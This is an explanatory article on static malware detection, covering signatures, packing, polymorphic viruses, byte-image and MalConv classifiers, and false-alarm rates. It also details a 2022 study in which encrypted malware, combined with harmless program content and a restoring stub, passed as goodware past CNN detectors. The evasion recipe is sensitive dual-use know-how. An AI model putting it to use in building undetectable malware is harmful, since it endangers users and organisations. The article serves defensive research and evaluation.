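# Polymorphic malware masked with benign code, and the deep-learning classifiers it deceives

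## How static detectors read a file, and what polymorphism changes

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal data or damage a machine. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects official US definitions, gives a more formal definition of malicious code as code intended to perform an unauthorised function that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. Goodware is harmless software. A malware detector sorts files into these two classes, and it can make mistakes by missing malware or by flagging goodware as malware.

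Polymorphic malware makes the sorting harder because its stored form changes from copy to copy while its behaviour stays the same. Antivirus companies met it around 1990 and found workable ways to detect it. The subject has come up again because many newer detectors use neural networks, which learn from labelled examples which patterns go with malware and can fail in their own ways. Researchers at the University of Salento showed this in 2022 with polymorphic malware that they had combined with harmless code.

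Malware detection needs some automation because there is so much new malware. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests security products, counted more than 30 million new malware strains and potentially unwanted programs in the first half of 2026. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, cite this figure as the reason detection methods have to keep improving.

Most of the files in question are executables, which hold instructions that a computer can run. Windows executables follow a layout called Portable Executable, or PE. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts in order. The file starts with an old DOS header, kept only for compatibility, followed by headers with the information Windows needs to load the program, a table giving the location of each section, and the sections themselves, which contain the compiled code, resources and initial values. Windows ignores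 any bytes after the last section when it loads the program. An executable can therefore contain many bytes that never run, and a detector that reads the whole file reads those too.

### Signatures, static analysis and dynamic analysis

The oldest way to find malware is to look for a known piece of it. In *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, Nachenberg (1997) explains how this worked for early viruses, which spread by attaching copies of themselves to other programs. Because the copies were identical, an analyst could pick a sequence of instructions that was unique to a new virus and present in every infection. The antivirus program then searched files for that sequence, called a signature.

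Signatures now take several forms. The simplest is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's whole contents. Analysts also write rules in a language called YARA, combining several text or byte patterns with logical conditions. According to Vhito and colleagues, analysts first check whether anyone has already reported the file. If nobody has, they examine it, write a signature, test that the signature does not match the wrong program, and send it to customers' machines. Signature matching is fast and raises few false alarms, but it requires somebody to have already analysed the malware or something very like it.

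Signature matching is one kind of static analysis, which means examining a file without running it. An analyst or a program can read the file's headers, the list of system functions it imports, its text strings, or its instructions. A static detector classifies a file from its contents in this way. Dynamic analysis means running the program in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, and recording what it does, such as which files it opens, what it sends over the network, and how it uses memory.

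Dynamic analysis gives more direct evidence because it observes the behaviour that makes malware malicious, but it uses more resources. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-Based Malware Classification Using 1D CNNs*, consider it too resource-intensive for large-scale use. Vhito and colleagues add that legitimate software sometimes behaves suspiciously, which causes false alarms, and that some malware holds back its harmful actions in a sandbox.

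Commercial products mix these methods, so a neural network that reads files is in practice one stage among several. In the arrangement that Vhito and colleagues describe, a scanner on the user's machine first compares an incoming file with known signatures. If none matches, a small machine-learning model scores the file. If the score is above a set level, the file goes to the vendor's servers for closer static and dynamic examination.

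### Packing, polymorphic malware and metamorphic malware

Packing stores a program in compressed or encrypted form, with a routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Packing appeals to malware authors because it changes the file's signature, according to the packing entry in MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Ordinary developers also pack their programs, often to protect intellectual property or make tampering harder.

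How well packing distinguishes malware from goodware depends on the dataset. According to *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), malware in researchers' training datasets is packed substantially more often than goodware, so a classifier can learn to associate packing with malice and miss what the program does. The dataset in *ViPER* (2026), which contains 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless Windows programs, has almost no such gap. An automatic tool marked 76.20% of the malicious programs and 73.08% of the harmless ones as packed, so a detector that flagged every packed file there would do hardly better than chance.

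Encryption was an early way to evade signatures. Cascade, a virus from 1987, stored itself in encrypted form. If each copy uses a different key, the body looks different every time, but the virus still needs a readable routine to decrypt itself. In the early encrypted viruses that routine was the same in every copy, so antivirus companies took their signatures from it. Nachenberg writes that most of these routines had only 10 to 15 distinct bytes or a little more, and that a short signature is more likely to appear by chance in a harmless program.

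The virus 1260, which Mark Washburn built from the viruses Cascade and Vienna, removed this last fixed part. Its code changed with every infection, including the portion that had to stay readable. The antivirus company Kaspersky, in its history *Year 1990*, counts 1260's family as the first polymorphic viruses, though Bassham and Polk (1992), in *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and External Attacks*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, date 1260 to 1989.

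Malware that changes form defeats a fixed signature because a signature must occur in every copy of the malware and must not occur in goodware. When both the encrypted body and the readable routine differ between copies, the only byte sequences that all copies share are very short or very common, and those occur in harmless programs too. A hash is even easier to defeat, since changing one bit of a file changes its hash.

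The decrypted body of these viruses stayed the same from copy to copy, and a virus has to decrypt itself to run. Antivirus scanners therefore began to run suspect programs in a simulated computer and search its memory for signatures. Nachenberg reports that this identified even complex polymorphic viruses accurately. However, most files on most machines are clean, and the scanner has to stop simulating each one at some point. Simulating every program for five minutes would have caught nearly everything, but it would have made the product too slow to use.

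Metamorphic malware has no such stable core, even in memory, because it rewrites its whole program into different instructions with the same effect. For example, doubling a number and adding it to itself give the same result. Older literature distinguishes metamorphic from polymorphic code, but the polymorphic-code entry in MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024) gives "metamorphic" as another name for polymorphic code.

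Harmless programs also vary between copies, so variation alone is not a reliable sign of malware. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, studied billions of program files from 100 million computers over a year and found that 94% of them appeared on a single machine. The share of known malware files that existed on only one machine rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015, but among all single-machine files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Microsoft's .NET system, for example, compiles programs separately on each machine, and some vendors embed a serial number or licence key in every copy they sell.

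### From bytes to a verdict

A neural network that classifies files directly needs no signature. Its input must be numbers in a regular arrangement, and a file already has this form because it is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255.

In a byte image, each of these numbers becomes the brightness of one greyscale pixel. Conti and colleagues proposed such images in 2008 to help human analysts spot regions with an unusual texture while scrolling through a file. Nataraj and colleagues used them for automatic classification in 2011. Usually, a program lays out the bytes row by row in a grid whose width depends on the file's size, then resizes the grid to fixed dimensions because most image networks expect inputs of one size. Long runs of zeros, often used as padding, appear as black areas.

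Resizing loses detail. A one-megabyte file has 1,048,576 bytes and a 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, so each pixel has to represent sixteen bytes. Another way is to truncate the file. The greyscale method in *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) keeps the first 50,176 bytes, enough to fill 224 by 224 pixels, and pads shorter files with zeros. Any bytes after that point in a longer file don't affect the result.

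The picture also places bytes next to each other that are far apart in the file and may be unrelated. In a grid 256 bytes wide, the byte directly below another one comes 256 places later in the file. Wilkie and colleagues object to images for this reason, and because rounding to whole pixel values adds noise. They resize the file as a one-dimensional signal instead, and report better classification from networks with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

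Other detectors take the byte sequence at its original resolution. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) credits MalConv, a network for Windows executables, with pioneering this approach, and describes input length as a major challenge because files can exceed several million bytes. MalConv takes sequences of 2,000,000 bytes. Its first step, an embedding, replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training. This is sensible because byte values are mostly codes, not quantities, so an instruction with code 116 is not "slightly more" than one with code 115.

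Image detectors and MalConv both belong to the family of convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN's basic part is the filter, a short row or small square of weights that the network slides along its input. At each position it multiplies the inputs under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. For a filter of length *k* on a sequence *x*, the response at position *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *w*₁*x*ᵢ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ + *b*,

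where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. Take a filter with the weights −1 and 1 and let *b* be zero. On the sequence 0, 0, 255, 255 its responses are 0, 255 and 0, so it reacts where the values jump and nowhere else. A real network has many filters, often in several layers, with later layers combining the responses of earlier ones into larger patterns.

Pooling then reduces the number of responses. Max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each stretch, and global max-pooling, which MalConv uses, keeps only each filter's largest response across the entire file. This preserves how strongly a pattern occurred, but not where or how often. A final layer in MalConv then weighs these numbers and combines them into one score. MalConv has 1,067,529 parameters in total. ResNet18, an image-recognition network that Ponte and colleagues include in their benchmark as a detector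 working on 256 by 256 byte images, has about eleven million.

During training, a program gives the network files with known labels and adjusts the weights step by step so that malware scores higher and goodware lower. The trained network gives each file a score, say between 0 and 1, and the detector flags every file that scores above a chosen threshold. Ponte and colleagues, following common practice, set the threshold so that 1% of goodware is wrongly flagged. One way to find this threshold is to score a large set of harmless files and place it just below the scores of the top 1%.

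### Error rates, and why rarity matters

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of all files it labels correctly, is (900 + 990) / 2,000, or 94.5%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless files it flags, is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Its evasion rate, the share of malicious files it labels harmless, is 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

Half of the files in this test are malicious, whereas nearly all files on a real machine are harmless. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that experiments on malware detection usually assume far more malware than users encounter. The table shows the same detector applied to a million files, of which one in 10,000 is malicious.

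| | Balanced test | One in 10,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Malicious files flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless files flagged | 10 | 9,999 |
| Evasion rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 98.9% | 0.9% |

The unchanged detector has the same evasion rate and false positive rate in both columns. *Echelon* (2021) explains that each rate is calculated within a single class, so the mix of malicious and benign files does not affect it, whereas accuracy depends on that mix. Accuracy rises here even though more than 99 in 100 alarms are now false. A program that never raised an alarm would catch no malware but still reach 99.99% accuracy on the same million files.

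Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the problem in practice. Its detector of malicious commands raised far more false alarms than expected, which were later traced to the rarity of real attacks.

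Li and colleagues' results allow a rough check with real files. Their classifier caught 92% of malicious one-off files at a false positive rate of 1.4%. If those rates held on the full mix of 80 harmless files to each malicious one, the classifier would raise 92 correct alarms and 112 false ones for every 100 malicious files. The actual share of false alarms should be lower, because Li and colleagues discard the obviously harmless files before they classify the rest. Even so, a ratio of 80 to 1 is much less skewed than one in 10,000.

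False alarms can block software that people need and take up analysts' time, and *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) notes that users may abandon a detector that raises too many. The paper therefore measures detectors by how much malware they catch at a false positive rate of 1%. Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more malware through, so an evasion rate means little without the false positive rate. For even half of the alarms from the detector in the table to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless file in 11,000, and it would still have to catch 90% of the malware. The 1% setting is useful for comparing detectors, but it is probably far too loose for a product that scans every file on a machine, unless an earlier step, such as a list of known harmless programs, has already removed most of them.

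## The case for detecting malware from its raw bytes

The case for detectors that learn from raw bytes starts with the limits of signatures. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, the 2017 paper that introduced MalConv, Raff, Barker and colleagues consider signatures inadequate because millions of new samples appear every day and most computers hold files that exist nowhere else. A network trained on labelled files doesn't need someone to write a rule for each threat, and it may learn patterns that also help it detect malware nobody has analysed.

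Using the raw bytes avoids having to extract the expert-defined features that many learned detectors rely on, such as the list of imported functions. Extracting these features means parsing the file according to the rules of its format, which malware often breaks. The extraction program therefore takes a lot of work to write, and more to maintain as malware authors adapt.

Dynamic analysis is resource-intensive, some malware hides its malicious behavior in a sandbox, and the test machine may not match the computers the malware targets. Raff and colleagues still expect dynamic analysis to be an important part of any long-term solution, but they left it out because of the complexity it would add.

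### Malware images in 2011

The earlier of the two landmark systems, described in *Malware Images* (Nataraj, Karthikeyan, Jacob and Manjunath, 2011), used byte images to sort malware into families. A family is a group of malicious programs, called variants, that share a code base and do almost the same thing. Sorting into families is easier than detection in one respect, because every file in the experiment was malware and the program only had to choose the right family.

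According to Nataraj's slides for *Malware Images*, the program chooses the picture's width from the file's size, from 32 pixels for files under 10 kilobytes to 1,024 for files over 1,000 kilobytes. It then computes GIST, a description of the picture's texture that computer-vision researchers used to tell kinds of scenery apart, such as coast and forest. To do this, it passes 20 filters over the picture, each tuned to patterns of a certain size and direction. It averages the strength of each filter's response within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, which gives 20 × 16 = 320 numbers per file. The program assigns an unknown file to the most common family among the three known files with the closest numbers. The method uses no neural network, and its training consists only of storing labelled examples.

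This method sorted 98% of 9,458 files into the correct family out of 25. The figure comes from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a collection into ten parts, classifies each part using the other nine as examples, and averages the results. The same year, Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues tried the method on four more collections in *A Comparative Assessment of Malware Classification using Binary Texture Analysis and Dynamic Analysis* (2011).

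| Collection | Files | Groups | Basis of the groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2011 experiment | 9,458 | 25 | Antivirus labels | 98% |
| Host-Rx | 393 | 6 | Antivirus labels | 95% |
| Malheur | 3,131 | 24 | Antivirus labels | 98% |
| VX Heavens | 63,002 | 531 | Antivirus labels | 73% |
| Anubis | 685,490 | 1,441 | Observed behaviour | 72% |

Accuracy falls on the two large collections. Some of the drop comes from the labels, because the researchers counted Startpage and Startpage.DE, for example, as different families and scored any confusion between them as an error. But 23 of the 531 VX Heavens families had accuracy below 10%, and some of these contained files that look nothing alike.

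The strongest argument for the method was its speed. On Host-Rx, dynamic analysis reached 98% against 95% for the images, but it took four minutes per file, compared with 60 milliseconds for the image method. The security company Symantec counted 286 million malware files in 2010. Nataraj and colleagues calculate that running them all would take more than 250 years of machine time, even at 30 seconds each. At 60 milliseconds each, processing them would take about 200 days. MalConv is also quick once trained. The speed score Ponte and colleagues give it works out to roughly 20 milliseconds per file on a desktop processor.

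### Why variants were expected to look alike

The image method relies on similarities between malware variants. According to the UCSB Vision Research Lab's *Signal Processing for Malware Analysis*, most new malware is modified from existing malware, so variants have almost the same content.

*A Signal Processing Approach To Malware Analysis*, Nataraj's 2015 doctoral thesis, counts the files that editing and packing can produce. If *M* original programs each appear in *N* edited versions, and every version also goes through *P* different packers, the result is *MN*(1 + *P*) files. One original with ten versions and eight packers gives 90 files. Each has its own hash, so a list of hashes needs 90 entries. A detector that learns what the files have in common needs only some of them as examples.

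Malware variants that differ by small edits clearly resemble each other. The thesis shows two variants of Regin, each 13,284 bytes long, that differ in 7 bytes and whose pictures are almost identical.

Packing is a harder case because a packed file looks quite different from the original. Nataraj claims that the packed variants of a family still resemble each other. Packers of the time transformed files in regular ways, so files that were similar before packing produced output with similar patterns, section sizes and total length. Nataraj and colleagues also found that a family rarely used more than one or two packers. *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) adds that families tend to disguise their code with custom tools, which also leave structural similarities.

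To test the claim, Nataraj took ten variants from each of ten families and packed each one separately with eight packers. With the unpacked originals, this made 900 files, and each combination of family and packer counted as a separate family. The method classified 99.44% of the files correctly, which is good evidence that packing with these tools did not erase the differences between families. However, every packer in the test set also appeared in the stored examples, and the researchers state that the method needs this to work.

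The argument from family resemblance therefore covers polymorphism only in part:

- It works best for variants with small edits, and for variants that went through a packer the detector has already met.
- If encryption with a new key for each copy leaves no visible pattern, the detector has only the headers, the sizes of the file and its sections, and a decryption routine that polymorphic malware varies too.
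- In metamorphic malware, any resemblance has to come from parts that the rewriting leaves alone, such as stored data or the general layout.

The Host-Rx results already suggest this limit. The image method had the most trouble with Virut, a polymorphic virus that infects other programs. Most of the Virut images looked different from each other, and the method classified 54 of the 66 samples correctly, against 61 for dynamic analysis. Nataraj and colleagues conceded that adversaries who knew about the method could disguise their malware to evade it.

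### MalConv step by step

Later researchers replaced the texture description with CNNs, and Raff and colleagues then stopped using the picture as well. The appendix to the 2017 version of *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* gives several reasons. One, which Wilkie and colleagues also raise, is that a picture places unrelated bytes side by side. A square filter on such a picture amounts to a one-dimensional filter with gaps, and Raff and colleagues found no benefit from filters with gaps in their own network.

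Their design is based on the fact that the contents of a Windows program can appear in almost any order. Only the old DOS header has a fixed position. It ends with a pointer to the main header, which points to everything else. A useful pattern can therefore appear anywhere in the file.

MalConv takes up to 2,000,000 bytes and replaces each one with the eight numbers learned for that byte value. It then applies 128 filters, each 500 bytes wide. The filters move forward 500 bytes at a time, dividing the file into 4,000 non-overlapping windows and producing 512,000 responses. Moving one byte at a time would produce about 256 million responses per file, too many for the graphics processors' memory.

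The convolution is "gated", which means that each filter has two sets of weights and computes two responses, *a* and *b*, for every window. The network combines them as

*g* = *a* × σ(*b*), where σ(*b*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ).

The function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so *b* controls how much of *a* gets through. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the result is 2.64. If *b* is −2, it is 0.36. The network can thus learn both a pattern and when it matters.

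Global max-pooling then keeps only the largest of each filter's 4,000 results, leaving 128 numbers for the whole file. Raff and colleagues found that this worked better than averaging. If a filter responds with 10 in one window and 0 in the other 3,999, the maximum is 10, while the average is 0.0025 and would have almost no influence. They were thinking of cases where somebody has injected malware into a normally harmless program, so only a small part of the file is malicious.

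The last layers combine the 128 numbers into one score for malware, *s*ₘ, and one for goodware, *s*₉. A function called softmax converts these into a probability of malware:

*p* = e^*s*ₘ / (e^*s*ₘ + e^*s*₉).

The paper reports that MalConv has 134,632 trainable parameters, which seems too few for this design. A filter that covers 500 bytes, with eight numbers per byte, needs 4,000 weights in each set. With two sets per filter, the 128 filters need 1,024,000 weights. Ponte and colleagues' count of about 1.07 million fits much better.

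### The original results

Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, half of them malicious, and later on about two million files from the same company. They tested it on two sets of files. The first had 77,349 other files from that company. The second had 43,967 malicious files from the public VirusShare collection and 21,854 harmless files from clean Windows installations with common applications.

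The table compares MalConv with two simpler detectors, one that looks for byte n-grams (exact short runs of bytes) and one that reads only the file's header. It gives two measures in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware and the share of harmless files that the detector labels correctly. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

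| Detector | Training files | Same company: balanced accuracy | Same company: AUC | Other sources: balanced accuracy | Other sources: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 400,000 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 98.5 |
| Byte n-grams | 400,000 | 92.5 | 97.9 | 87.0 | 98.4 |
| Header only | 400,000 | 83.7 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| MalConv | 2 million | 90.9 | 98.2 | 94.0 | 98.1 |
| Byte n-grams | 2 million | 91.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 93.4 |

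On files from the same company, the n-gram detector has the higher balanced accuracy with both amounts of training data. MalConv does better on files from other sources, where five times as much training data raised its balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 94.0%, while the n-gram detector's fell from 87.0% to 82.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to n-grams needing exact matches, so changing a single byte removes the feature.

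These figures were encouraging for a first attempt but well short of what a product needs. A balanced accuracy of 90.9% means the evasion rate and the false positive rate average 9.1%. Raff and colleagues put more weight on AUC because they imagined using the network to rank files for human analysts, who can spend more than ten hours on a single file.

### What a test from the same collection shows

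When researchers randomly split one collection into training and test files, the test shows whether a detector has found something that separates the classes in files gathered that way. It also allows a fair comparison between detectors, but it gives little information about what a detector has learned.

Raff and colleagues reported that detectors trained on goodware from clean Windows installations, as in many earlier studies, learned to recognise files "from Microsoft" and failed on harmless files from the antivirus company. A random split could not have exposed this, because the harmless test files would have come from Microsoft too. A random split can also hide poor performance on newer files. In the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, MalConv had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 on a random split of its own collection and 0.52 on files from later years.

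Copies shared between training and test data are another difficulty, but the 2011 result holds up better than one might expect. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined Malimg, the public collection of 25 malware families behind that result. In a random split, 14.6% of the test images had an exact copy in the training set, and 33% had an exact or near copy. Removing the copies and retraining modern networks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on Malimg and by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five other collections.

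Defenders of the method could reply that near copies belong in the test, since the whole purpose is to recognise slightly altered malware. That is reasonable if most new malware is slightly altered old malware. But file-similarity tools, which need less computation, can also find near copies, so a neural network's success on them is little reason to prefer it.

### The link between appearance and function

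Detecting malware from raw bytes assumes that a file's bytes reflect what the program does. The Anubis result is probably the best early evidence for this. The programs in that collection were grouped by how they behaved when run, and the image method assigned 72% of the files to the correct one of 1,441 groups without running them.

A classifier can also be right for reasons unrelated to what a program does. For the bachelor's thesis *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, Cardeira (2026) trained image classifiers on 14 groups of Windows and Linux programs. On files encrypted with a random key, the classifier trained on greyscale images was still right at least 99% of the time. A much simpler classifier, given only each file's size, was right at least 94% of the time. This dataset may be unusually easy, but the result shows that high accuracy on encrypted malware doesn't prove that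 the image retains any trace of the program's behaviour.

Files that look alike can also do different things. In MaleX, a collection of about a million Windows programs, Larson and Leach found 17,317 pictures that belong to groups of identical pictures containing both malware and goodware. Some of these may be labelling errors, and shrinking files to 256 by 256 pixels probably hides some real differences. *Novel Feature Extraction, Selection and Fusion for Effective Malware Family Classification* (2015) gives another reason, which is that unrelated malware families may store the same icons or other image files, and this can lead a classifier to confuse them.

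MalConv's behaviour only partly supports the assumption. Raff and colleagues identified the 500-byte regions that determined its verdicts on 224 files. Between 58% and 61% of these regions were in the header, and only about one in seven were in the sections that normally hold program code. Regions from a common packer, UPX, sometimes counted towards malware and sometimes towards goodware, which the researchers took as a sign that MalConv had not simply learned to treat packed files as malware. Max-pooling can pick out a single malicious passage in a large harmless file, but only if the passage's stored bytes differ from goodware in a way the network has learned.

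## The 2022 experiment in which masked malware passed as goodware

A detector that judges a file by its bytes can recognise malicious content only if the bytes show it in some form. In 2022, Catalano, Chezzi and two colleagues at the University of Salento in Italy tested such detectors on disguised malware in *Deceiving AI-based Malware Detection through Polymorphic Attacks*, published in *Computers in Industry*. They trained well-known image networks to separate malware from goodware, then gave them malware that the researchers had encrypted and combined with the content of harmless programs. The networks labelled almost all of it harmless. The researchers were concerned about malware in networked industrial control systems, but the experiment used ordinary Linux and Windows programs.

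Catalano and colleagues argue that the high accuracy of CNNs in earlier malware studies depends on the assumption that a program's stored bytes faithfully represent what it does. Malware authors can break that assumption with encryption, and a network trained only on ordinary malware may then misclassify the program. The researchers consider CNNs a strong aid against malware but conclude that nobody should rely on them alone.

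### Six detectors trained on ordinary files

The malware came from VirusShare, the public collection that Raff and colleagues also used. For goodware, the researchers copied applications and other programs from installed operating systems. This gave them 8,674 Linux files (4,544 malicious and 4,130 harmless) and 15,439 Windows files (7,493 malicious and 7,946 harmless). They used 70% of each set for training, 15% for checking a network's progress during training (validation), and the remaining 15% for testing. The test sets had 1,302 Linux files and 2,316 Windows files.

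The researchers turned each file into a byte image and trained three CNNs on the images for each operating system, six in all. VGG16 has sixteen layers of adjustable weights. ResNet50v2 has about fifty, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and InceptionV3 runs filters of several sizes in parallel. All three come from research on recognising objects in photographs. Malware researchers often start with versions already trained on photographs because the early layers can detect edges and textures (Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari, 2025, *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*). Catalano and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

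The paper defines a malware detector as a function with three possible answers: malicious, benign and undecidable. The researchers' networks can give only the first two, so a "benign" verdict can mean either that a file shows clear signs of goodware or that it shows no clear signs of either class.

The table gives the results on the ordinary test files. The evasion and false positive rates are calculated from the share of each class that the researchers report as correctly labelled.

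| Detector | Accuracy | Evasion rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, VGG16 | 99.77% | 0.15% | 0.32% |
| Linux, ResNet50v2 | 99.62% | 0.59% | 0.16% |
| Linux, InceptionV3 | 99.39% | 1.03% | 0.16% |
| Windows, VGG16 | 86.83% | 12.46% | 13.84% |
| Windows, ResNet50v2 | 89.25% | 15.12% | 6.63% |
| Windows, InceptionV3 | 86.74% | 21.71% | 5.29% |

Two of these rates correct what are evidently misprints in the open-access preprint. Its goodware row for VGG16 on Windows repeats the Linux figures, including the 99.68% of goodware labelled correctly. On 1,192 harmless files, that would mean about four false alarms and an overall accuracy of 93.8%, not the stated 86.83%. The correct rate can be calculated from the malware row. VGG16 detected 984 of the 1,124 malicious files, and 85.64% of its alarms were correct, so it raised 1,149 alarms, of which 165 were false. That is 13.84%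 of the goodware, which gives exactly the stated accuracy.

The other misprint is InceptionV3's detection rate on Linux malware, which the preprint lists as 99.97%. No whole number of files out of 682 gives that percentage. A rate of 98.97%, or 675 files, fits the other figures in the row.

Catalano and colleagues say these results confirm that image-based detection is promising and reliable. The Linux results support this for files collected in this way, since the three networks made only three, five and eight mistakes. The Windows networks were weak even before any attack. At VGG16's false positive rate, scanning a million harmless files would raise about 138,000 false alarms. The researchers also write that they configured the detector to avoid missing malware, but on Windows both ResNet50v2 and InceptionV3 missed malware more often than they flagged goodware.

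### The masked files and the first-round results

Each masked file had three parts: a small program that restores the malware when the file runs, content from a goodware program, and the encrypted malware, known as the payload. The researchers intended the goodware content to raise a network's score for goodware and the encryption to lower its score for malware. They call the method polymorphic because combining the same malware with different goodware changes the file's signature but not its behaviour.

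The payloads came from the training sets and the goodware content from the test sets. The researchers tested the unchanged networks on 591 masked Linux files and 487 masked Windows files.

| Detector | Masked files | Caught | Evasion rate | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, VGG16 | 591 | 0 | 100% | −0.999995 |
| Linux, ResNet50v2 | 591 | 0 | 100% | −0.999816 |
| Linux, InceptionV3 | 591 | 0 | 100% | −0.996308 |
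| Windows, VGG16 | 487 | 2 | 99.59% | −0.717704 |
| Windows, ResNet50v2 | 487 | 32 | 93.42% | −0.827743 |
| Windows, InceptionV3 | 487 | 12 | 97.53% | −0.712381 |

The classifiers misjudged the masked malware in all 1,773 verdicts on Linux and were right in only 46 of 1,461 on Windows. Chance in the choice of files cannot explain so many errors. A network that could catch even 1% of such files would miss 591 in a row less than one time in 300.

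An evasion rate can include malware that the detector would have missed anyway. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this by attacking only malware that the detector caught beforehand. When it compares several detectors, it uses only files that all of them caught, and it reports how well each one detects unaltered malware. Catalano and colleagues do not report how many of their payloads the networks recognised before masking.

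The correction would be small, however. If InceptionV3 on Windows had caught the same share of the 487 payloads in their ordinary form as it did of malware in the test set, 78.29%, it would have caught about 381. It caught only 12 of the masked files, so masking would have caused it to miss at least 369 of those 381, or 97%. The same calculation gives about 92% for ResNet50v2 and more than 99% for VGG16. On Linux the networks missed at most about 1% of ordinary malware, so the correction hardly matters there.

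On Windows, ResNet50v2, InceptionV3 and VGG16 each labelled masked malware harmless at least as often as real goodware. ResNet50v2 labelled 93.42% of masked malware and 93.37% of goodware harmless. The figures were 97.53% and 94.71% for InceptionV3, and 99.59% and 86.16% for VGG16.

The ResNet50v2 results are what one would expect if the model classified files only by their goodware content. The 32 masked files it caught would then be ordinary false alarms about the goodware, not evidence that it detected the malware. But VGG16's results don't fit this explanation. It wrongly flagged 13.84% of ordinary goodware, so it should have flagged about 67 of the 487 masked files, but it flagged two. The other parts of the files may have pushed its scores further towards goodware, or the goodware used may have been easier than average for it to classify. Catalano and colleagues do not say how they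 chose the 591 and 487 files, or how many different goodware programs went into them.

### What the classification margins add

An evasion rate counts wrong verdicts but doesn't measure how close they were. The researchers never define the "mean classification margin" in their tables, but it seems to measure this. The term usually means the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other class. If the two scores add up to 1, the margin runs from −1 (complete confidence in the wrong answer) through 0 (a tie) to 1 (complete confidence in the right answer). The numbers in the tables fit this reading.

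A margin *m* on a malicious file then corresponds to a goodware score of (1 − *m*) / 2. For VGG16 on Windows, the mean margin of −0.717704 gives an average goodware score of 0.86. The Windows averages for ResNet50v2 and InceptionV3 are 0.91 and 0.86. On Linux, all the averages are above 0.998. These scores are not measured probabilities, and a network can give a score near 1 and be wrong every time, as VGG16 was here.

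Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped VGG16 on Linux. A defender could set a detector to flag every file with a malware score above, say, 0.2 instead of 0.5, and accept more false alarms. But VGG16's mean margin on Linux is so close to −1 that none of the 591 files can have had a malware score above about 0.002.

A lower threshold is more likely to help on Windows, where the mean malware score of 0.14 may include some files just below 0.5. But the average does not show how many such files there were, and VGG16 already flagged about one in seven harmless Windows programs at the existing threshold. A real product would need a higher threshold, which would let masked files pass even more easily.

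### Whether the better detectors were the more fragile

The masked files passed as goodware most often on Linux, where the networks had also done best on ordinary files. Catalano and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that a network with excellent results on ordinary malware may have adapted more closely to the way malware is normally stored, and may therefore do worse when malware takes another form.

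The comparison between Linux and Windows uses only two datasets, which differ in file format, size, and the malware and goodware they contain. Any of these differences could affect both ordinary accuracy and evasion. The gap in evasion is also small. For VGG16 it amounts to two Windows files out of 487, which could easily be chance.

The Windows results alone go against the suggestion. ResNet50v2 was the most accurate of the three classifiers and had the lowest evasion rate. VGG16 and InceptionV3 were almost equally accurate, with 2,011 and 2,009 correct classifications, but VGG16 detected 2 masked files and InceptionV3 detected 12.

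On Linux the evasion rates are identical, so the networks can be compared only by their margins. These follow the order that the researchers' interpretation predicts: VGG16 was the most accurate and the most confidently wrong, and InceptionV3 was the least accurate and the least confidently wrong. However, the accuracy ranking depends on three, five and eight mistakes among 1,302 files, too few to show which network is better. ResNet50v2 on Windows also gives the interpretation some support, because it had the most negative mean margin despite detecting the most masked files.

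The extreme Linux margins may also have a simpler explanation. A network that separates two classes almost perfectly in training tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, whether it is right or wrong, so near-total confidence in the wrong answer may only show that the two classes of Linux files were easy to tell apart.

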